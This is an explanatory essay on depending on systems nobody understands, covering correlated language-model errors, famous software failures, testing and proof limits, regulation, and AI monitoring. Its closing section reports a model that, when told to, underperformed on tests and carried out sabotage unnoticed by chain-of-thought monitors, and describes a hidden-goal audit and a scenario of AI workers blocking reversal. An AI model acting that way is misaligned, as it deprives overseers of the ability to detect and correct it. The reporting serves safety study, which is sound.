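Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever its rival does. But when both use it, one of them hires the outstanding applicant only 70% of the time, compared with 75% when both use recruiters. Although each recruiter is less accurate than the algorithm, two do better together because the second often spots someone the first missed. Running the same algorithm a second time adds nothing. However, an algorithm that found the outstanding applicant 80% of the time would be better for everyone, even if both firms used it.

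Buying language models from different companies may not solve the problem, because the models often make the same mistakes. In 2025, Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models guessing at random among the three wrong options of a four-option question would match a third of the time. More accurate models made especially similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. Shashwat Goel and colleagues also found that mistakes become more alike as models become more capable.

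These figures might exaggerate the similarity. If the answer key is wrong, for example, two good models will both give the right answer and count as making the same mistake. It is also unclear how well shared mistakes on exam questions predict shared failures at work. But the results suggest that ten firms using ten different models shouldn't assume their failures will be independent.

### Three failures of ordinary software

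Programs written by people, not learned designs, caused the three best-known examples of fast or widespread software failure, and investigators could read those programs afterwards. The examples are still useful because they involve the speed and connections that would make a fault in an uninspected system dangerous.

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell sharply and recovered within minutes. Zittrain says the crash wiped more than $1 trillion from the main indices for 36 minutes. According to the regulators' report that September, an investment company had set a program to sell about $4.1 billion of contracts tied to share prices. The program sold at 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, whatever the price. Other programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume, so the first program sold faster. In one 14-second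 period, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their holdings by only about 200.

Researchers still disagree about how much that one selling program mattered. It is clearer that the fall in these contracts stopped because the exchange automatically paused trading in them for five seconds. Nobody had to diagnose the problem before the pause, and prices began to recover soon afterwards.

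On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, an American trading firm, lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. A technician had installed new software on seven of its eight servers but missed the eighth. The new software reused an old setting, which on the eighth server switched on code that the firm had stopped using in 2003. That server sent out millions of unwanted orders. The firm's engineers then removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which made those run the old code too. People who are losing about $10 million a minute can't take an hour to work out what is happening, which was Wiener's point about time.

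The CrowdStrike outage affected many more companies. CrowdStrike makes security software that runs deep inside Windows, where a fault can crash the whole computer. On 19 July 2024, it sent out an update that used 21 inputs, but the software on customers' computers supplied only 20. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines crashed. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to airlines, banks and hospitals. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many computers by hand.

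These incidents show that diagnosing a fault and withdrawing a system are separate tasks. CrowdStrike could withdraw its update quickly because an earlier version still worked. A firm could also withdraw a learned system that nobody understands, if it had kept an earlier version that still worked with everything built around it. Knight's engineers had an earlier version too, but they had misdiagnosed the fault, so reverting to it made things worse.

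Connections between systems determine how far a failure spreads. If each failed system causes $R$ others to fail on average, one failure leads to a total of

$$1+R+R^2+\cdots=\frac{1}{1-R}$$

as long as $R$ is below 1. The total is 2 when $R$ is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9, and 20 when it is 0.95. When $R$ is 1 or more, a cascade can continue until few connected systems are left to fail. An economy can therefore become much more fragile through a small increase in how closely its systems depend on one another. Each firm knows at most its own connections, so probably nobody knows $R$ for the economy as a whole.

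*What failure looks like* describes a cascade of this kind among AI systems. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack causes a few systems to fail. Their failures create conditions that other systems weren't trained for, so those fail too. Christiano thinks that people might then be unable to recover without the machines, and that reducing their dependence in advance could be very expensive.

He goes further in a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP. Once people have delegated their work to 100 billion AI workers, he says, they will have no other way to get it done, and the AI workers could also stop people from reversing the change. Banks already face the first problem with their old software. AI systems resisting removal is more speculative, because it requires them to have aims of their own, but people could be stuck with a system even if it doesn't resist.

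### Nobody knows how to make a pencil

People already rely on economies that no one fully understands. In *I, Pencil* (1958), the American writer Leonard Read claimed that no single person knows how to make a pencil. Making one takes loggers, graphite miners, chemists who make lacquer, and the people who build all their tools. The economist Friedrich Hayek had explained in 1945 how such people cooperate. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and the people who use it start to use less. They don't need to know whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for the metal. So it isn't obvious why people should worry about relying on a radio chip that nobody understands.

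No one knows how to make a whole pencil, but someone understands each step. The miner knows about graphite and the chemist knows about lacquer, so when the lacquer starts to peel, the factory can call the chemist. If a learned system handled that step and no one had ever inspected it, the factory would have no one to call who understood it.

Economies have always relied on some processes that people knew they could trust without knowing why. People baked bread for thousands of years before anyone knew that yeast was alive. Surgeons have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s, and researchers are still working out how they make people unconscious.

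Bakers could manage without understanding yeast because it behaved much the same from one year to the next. A baker also found out within hours if her dough hadn't risen, and she could get more yeast from a neighbour. Anaesthetists don't fully understand their drugs either, but they watch each patient closely and have other drugs available.

An antenna found by machine search would probably be as safe to rely on as yeast. Its shape doesn't change, engineers can measure its signal, and a conventional antenna could replace it. An AI system that writes a bank's software is different because its supplier may change it every few months, a fault in its code could stay hidden for a year, and other banks may be using the same model. The pencil is good evidence against the claim that every part of an economy needs someone who understands it, but it does little to answer worries about systems that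 change often, fail without anyone noticing and have no independent replacement.

The flash crash also shows where Hayek's explanation can fail. Prices help strangers cooperate because they usually reflect what somebody knows about supply or demand. During the crash, some shares in large companies briefly sold for a cent. Those prices contained no information about the companies, but a program that treated them as accurate could still have acted on them.

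### How dependent are firms already?

Most surveys measure how many firms use AI, not how many would struggle without it. A company that uses a chatbot to draft advertisements counts as a user, even though it could easily do without the chatbot. In a McKinsey survey published in late 2025, 88% of respondents said their organisations regularly used AI in at least one part of their business, but only about a third said they had begun to use it widely across the organisation.

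A survey of British financial firms, published by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority in November 2024, found that three-quarters of them used AI. Of the firms using it, 46% said they only partly understood the AI they used, while 34% said they understood it completely. Outside suppliers provided about a third of the uses, and the three most common model suppliers accounted for 44% of all the model suppliers that firms named.

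Other answers were more reassuring. Just over half of the uses involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% made decisions with no human involvement. Firms rated the importance of 16% of their uses to the business as high and 62% as low. Many financial firms were therefore using systems they didn't fully understand, but mostly for work they could do without. These figures are almost two years old, and AI has improved a great deal since.

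In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that a flaw in widely used models could lead many financial firms to misjudge the same risks, and that similar models could lead firms to buy and sell at the same time. In October 2025, the Financial Stability Board, which brings together regulators from the largest economies, reported that most authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring AI and lacked good data on which suppliers the firms depended on.

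In January 2026, the Treasury Committee of Britain's House of Commons criticised financial authorities for waiting to see what happened with AI. It called for AI-specific stress tests, in which firms would have to show how they would cope with a major failure. It also complained that the government hadn't yet put any AI or cloud company under the rules for critical suppliers, which had existed for about a year.

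Even willing firms would struggle to provide the missing data on suppliers. Ten banks might buy fraud detection from ten software companies that all rent the same language model. Each bank's records would then name a different supplier. To find out that the banks could all fail together, a regulator would have to ask the software companies which model they rent, and then ask the model's provider which data centres it uses.

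## What can stand in for understanding?

People can rely safely on a design that nobody understands if they have other good evidence about how it will behave. A proof is the strongest evidence, but it covers only the requirement that somebody wrote down. Tests and years of safe use can reveal problems that nobody thought to write down, but only in conditions similar to those already encountered. When this evidence is misleading, fallbacks and staged releases can limit the damage. People hoped to recover some understanding of AI models by reading the models' written reasoning, but OpenAI reported in September 2026 that this had become less dependable.

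### Proving that a design is right

Algebra is enough to check AlphaEvolve's way of multiplying matrices, and OpenAI used software to show that its rewritten circuits behaved like the originals. For example, a search might replace an engineer's circuit that computes "(a and b) or (a and c)" with one that computes "a and (b or c)", which needs one fewer gate. The checking software feeds the same inputs to both circuits and adds a gate that outputs 1 when their outputs differ. It then looks for an input that makes this gate output 1, or for a proof that no such input exists. Here, both circuits output 0 when a is 0 and "b or c" when a is 1, and these two cases cover all eight possible inputs, so the circuits always agree.

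An equivalence check doesn't show that the original circuit was right. In 1994, a mathematician found that Intel's Pentium processor gave slightly wrong answers to some divisions because a table inside it was missing entries. A smaller circuit that behaved identically would have passed an equivalence check and made the same mistakes. Replacing the processors cost Intel about $475 million.

Engineers can instead prove that a design meets a written requirement, but the requirement has to be complete. If a program for sorting names is required only to produce output in alphabetical order, a program that deletes every name also meets the requirement.

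Proofs have also taken a lot of work. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that seL4, the core of a small operating system, does what its specification says. The program had about 8,700 lines and took roughly two person-years to write. The proof and its tools took about 20, and the researchers still had to assume that the compiler and the processor worked properly.

AI may make proofs much faster to produce. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports OpenAI's claim that one of its models took about 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and another 17 hours to formalise and verify the solution. On those figures, verification added only about a fifth to the time.

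### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, produced largely by an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation in which the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

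Many of the results come with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. A reader doesn't have to trust the model, because Lean accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms and what has already been proved. But Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that only about 42% of the main results have Lean proofs. If each family has one main result, about 216 main results lack a Lean proof. OpenAI warned that some of the results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

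OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day of releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. A faithful translation of the faulty argument into Lean would have failed at the sign error. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Scientific American that he expected most of the results to be right or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

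Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. Suppose the model correctly solved 350 of the 4,000 problems and wrote a convincing but wrong proof for 1% of the rest. The published results would then include about 37 wrong proofs alongside the 350 correct ones, so nearly one in ten would be wrong. A reader who saw only the claimed successes couldn't estimate that error rate.

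Checking by hand is slow. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory. He thought only seven were notable, and only one had a formally verified proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* notes that a Lean proof doesn't establish that a result is new or important.

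### When the proof and the paper disagree

A Lean proof can be correct even when the written proof it is meant to translate is wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrate this with the claim that $p(x)=x^3-x^2-x+1$ is never negative when $x\ge-1$. The claim is true, because $p(x)=(x-1)^2(x+1)$. They gave ChatGPT a proof that mistakenly used $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, which equals −1 at $x=0$ where $p(x)$ equals 1, and asked it to write that argument in Lean. ChatGPT returned a Lean proof that used the correct formula and passed the check.

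They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. At one point, the paper takes a function $F$ and finds the function $N^{-1}F$ whose slope in a certain direction is $F$. It then limits how large $N^{-1}F$ and its derivatives can be. The paper and the Lean code give different limits:

$$\text{Paper: }\lVert N^{-1}F\rVert_{C^m}\le C_m\lVert F\rVert_{C^{m+4}}\qquad\text{Lean: }\lVert N^{-1}F\rVert_{C^m}\le K_m\lVert F\rVert_{C^{m+5}}$$

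Here, $\lVert F\rVert_{C^m}$ is the largest size reached by $F$ or any of its derivatives up to order $m$. The Lean version is weaker because it needs information about one more derivative of $F$. It can still be enough to prove the final theorem, but a mathematician who used the paper's stronger bound in other work would be relying on a claim that this part of the Lean code doesn't prove.

Bastounis and colleagues don't claim the paper is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem. OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs.

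Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no program could translate mathematical writing faithfully in every case. Their claim concerns the worst case, so it doesn't prevent a person from checking a particular translation. People who only want to know whether a theorem is true can leave the long proof to the computer and check that the formal theorem and its definitions mean what they should. They need to check much more if they want to learn from the argument.

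Outsiders can't do any of this without seeing the proof. On 26 October, OpenAI said its model had solved part of another famous problem by proving that the Yang–Mills theory used in particle physics exists mathematically. The company has kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it.

### How much testing is enough?

Most designs have no complete written requirement to prove, so people test them. Suppose a design has a chance $p$ of failing in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it passes $n$ trials in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value that makes this chance 5%:

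$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

After 3,000 trials without a failure, we can be fairly confident that the design fails less than once in 1,000 trials. That is good enough for many products, but aircraft designers usually aim to make catastrophic failures rarer than one in a billion flight hours. We would need about three billion hours of testing without a failure, or 340,000 years, to show this. With 10,000 copies running at once, it would still take 34 years.

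In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered an even stricter target of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that just met it would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing.

They also examined a shortcut in which engineers fix bugs and extrapolate from how quickly the failure rate falls. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs at the first stage and on less than 0.1% by the sixth. If this trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes. But the last of those bugs would appear so rarely that finding it would take more than 300,000 years.

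Another shortcut is to run two separately written programs and rely on them not to fail together. If each fails in one hour out of 100,000, and the failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour once in 10 billion hours. Engineers could check each program's failure rate by running about 34 copies for a year. But they would also have to show that the failures were independent, and Butler and Finelli argue that no feasible experiment can show this for such rare failures. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of a program, written separately from the same requirements, on a million inputs. Two or more versions failed on 1,255 of them, about ten times as many as independence would predict.

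Testing is much more practical for systems that rarely have to act. Suppose a system handles one input a day, and a computer can test each input in a tenth of a second. By Butler and Finelli's calculation, testing against their target would then take about 1.3 years instead of 1.14 million. They warn that the tester also needs to know whether each answer is right, which often takes longer than running the test.

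Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that only "relatively modest" claims about reliability can be justified scientifically. Ashmore (2014) is more hopeful, arguing in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can measure reliability in at least one useful case, though probably not in all. He adds that engineers who only follow a standard may miss ways to reduce risk.

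The count of successful trials also starts again when the software changes, unless engineers can show that the change doesn't matter. If a supplier runs 1,000 copies of a program for four months and then replaces it, even a record with no failures covers only about 2.9 million hours. That is enough to rule out a failure rate above about one per million hours, but only for the old program.

The 3/n bound also holds only if future conditions resemble those in the test. The Ariane 5 rocket reused navigation software that had worked well on Ariane 4. On its first flight, in June 1996, Ariane 5 built up sideways speed much faster than Ariane 4 had, and a number became too large for the space the program had set aside for it. The rocket was destroyed less than a minute after launch. More flights of Ariane 4 would not have revealed the problem.

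### Drugs that nobody can explain

In 2019, the philosopher Alex London argued that it is a mistake to insist on explanations from medical AI. Doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades, although researchers still aren't sure why it works. London thinks doctors should care more about whether careful tests show that a system is accurate and helps patients.

A convincing explanation can be harmful if it replaces a test. In the 1980s, doctors knew that people with extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die, so they prescribed drugs to suppress the extra beats. The explanation made sense, and the drugs did suppress them. But in a large trial, 63 of the 755 patients who took one of two such drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo.

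The best reply to London is that people can use unexplained drugs safely because of the safeguards around them. Companies must test a new drug in trials before selling it. Doctors limit the dose, and with lithium they also measure its level in the patient's blood, because a harmful level isn't far above a useful one. If problems appear later, the company or the regulator can withdraw the drug. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, after a trial found that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. By then it had been on sale for five years, and tens of millions of people had taken it.

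London could accept nearly all of this, since he also asks for careful tests. The disagreement matters more outside medicine, where a company can often start using a searched design without a trial or a plan for withdrawing it. Trials are also expensive. Thomas Moore and colleagues estimated in 2018 that a typical trial used to approve a new drug in America cost $19 million. A drug trial stays relevant for years because the molecule doesn't change, but a software company is unlikely to spend that much on every update.

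### Limiting the damage

People who can't rule out a failure can still prepare for it. In March 2019, hackers locked thousands of computers at Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium company. Some of its factories kept working because staff switched to manual controls and paper, and retired workers came back to show them how. The company still lost about £45 million within a few months. Its fallback depended partly on people who had learned the job before computers did it. Bainbridge suspected the same of early automated plants. To keep such a fallback after those people have gone, a company has to pay other staff to practise it.

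Using different suppliers helps only if their systems fail at different times, and language models from different companies often make the same mistakes. Keeping a conventional design as a backup may therefore protect better than adding a second AI model, even if the conventional design performs somewhat worse. A bank might keep a simple rule for approving payments and use it while engineers investigate its main system.

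Staged release means giving a new version to a few users first. If CrowdStrike had sent its faulty update to 1% of the affected machines and waited, it might have crashed about 85,000 of them instead of 8.5 million. This works well for faults that appear quickly. Suppose a company runs an update on 1,000 machines for a day before sending it to everyone else. If the update fails once in 10,000 hours on average, the company has a 91% chance of seeing at least one failure. If it fails once in 10 million hours, the chance is about 0.2%. Waiting longer would help, but delaying a security update leaves the other machines open to attack.

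Outside audits can find problems that a company would prefer to overlook. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers who use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor compare the tools' results across sexes and ethnic groups. But in 2024, Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found published audits for only 18. Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, so nobody knows how many of the others were breaking it. An auditor can also complete the required comparison without learning how a tool makes its choices.

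### What the law requires

Two articles of the European Union's AI Act deal directly with this problem for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and the safety of electricity supplies.

- Article 13 requires the maker to design the system so that the organisations using it can interpret its output. The maker must also supply instructions that cover its accuracy, its limitations and the foreseeable risks.
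- Article 14 requires a design that people can oversee effectively. They must be able to understand the system's limitations, override its output and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias.

Neither article requires anyone to know why the system works. Telling people about automation bias may not do much to prevent it, since even very experienced radiologists often followed wrong suggestions.

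These duties were due to begin in August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that they will now begin on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. In 2021, the European Commission estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth €170,000, and that human oversight would cost its user another €5,000 to €8,000 a year.

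The act leaves out many designs that machine search produces. A radio chip designed by search is probably not an AI system under the act, because the chip is a fixed pattern of metal and other materials. Ordinary software may also fall outside these articles, even if an AI wrote all of it. The act specifically excludes fraud detection from its high-risk financial uses, so Articles 13 and 14 would not help the ten banks whose fraud detectors all rely on the same language model.

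American bank regulators replaced their main guidance on models in April 2026. Under the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a bank should keep a list of its models, check them before use, compare their predictions with what happens, and have independent experts challenge them. A bank that buys a model should find out how it works and how well it performs. When a bank can't examine the theory behind a model, the regulators suggest comparing the model with others or using interpretability measures. They also advise banks to consider whether several of their models rely on the same data or assumptions.

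The guidance isn't binding. The regulators write that they won't criticise a bank for failing to follow it, though they may still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe or illegal practices. They expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The guidance also excludes generative AI, such as language models, and agentic AI, which can carry out tasks by itself, because regulators say these are new and changing quickly. It therefore covers a neural network that predicts which borrowers will default, but not a language model that writes the bank's software. Most ordinary software is excluded too, including the old COBOL programs that few people understand. American Banker complains that this leaves banks to work out many questions about AI for themselves. The regulators have promised to ask for public comments on AI models, according to the consultancy Protiviti.

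### Reading a model's reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called a chain of thought, can show that a model is planning to cheat. People can't read all of it, so companies use other AI models to monitor it.

In its *Safety overview* (3 September 2026), OpenAI reported that chain-of-thought monitoring works less well for GPT-6 Astra than for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is better at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought and less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to avoid detection, it could deliberately do badly on a test without the monitor noticing. It could also sometimes carry out sabotage without being caught by the monitors. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's more detailed report, which calls the decrease "substantial".

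OpenAI found most of this by instructing the model to evade its monitors, which doesn't show that the model would evade them unprompted. The company also says Astra behaves better than Sol overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. But a model that is harder to monitor might also receive fewer flags. If the monitor caught 80% of Sol's misbehaviour and only 40% of Astra's, the number of flags would halve even if both models behaved equally badly. OpenAI's other tests therefore matter, and it says they also found Astra more likely to respect safety and security limits.

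Monitoring costs money too. OpenAI checks every external use of Astra that involves tools and says the computing cost is "significant", but gives no figure.

The problem may get worse as developers change how models work. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses a looped transformer, which passes information through the same neural network layers several times. A model like this can do more of its reasoning before it writes anything. Several safety experts told Fortune they were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody could read any of a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning readable.

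A model's written reasoning can also mislead when the model isn't trying to hide anything. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how a small Claude model added 36 and 59. One part of its network estimated the rough size of the answer, while another calculated the last digit, 5. When they asked the model how it had got 95, it described the method children learn at school, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1.

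The researchers found this out through interpretability, the direct study of the numbers inside a neural network. It can reveal reasoning that a model doesn't write down, but it takes a lot of work. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and a prompt of a few dozen words could take several hours to analyse. At three hours each, one researcher could study fewer than 600 prompts a year. Engineers could use this method to investigate a strange failure, but not to check every decision a system makes.

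Researchers can also train a probe, a simple program that checks those numbers for a particular pattern while the model runs. Probes need little extra computation, because the model has already calculated the numbers. But training a probe requires examples of the behaviour it should detect, so it may miss a kind of failure that nobody has seen before.

In another experiment from 2025, Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked four teams to discover it. Three teams could examine the model's internal numbers and its training data, and they succeeded within three days. The fourth, which did not succeed, could only ask the model questions, like most companies that rent a language model.
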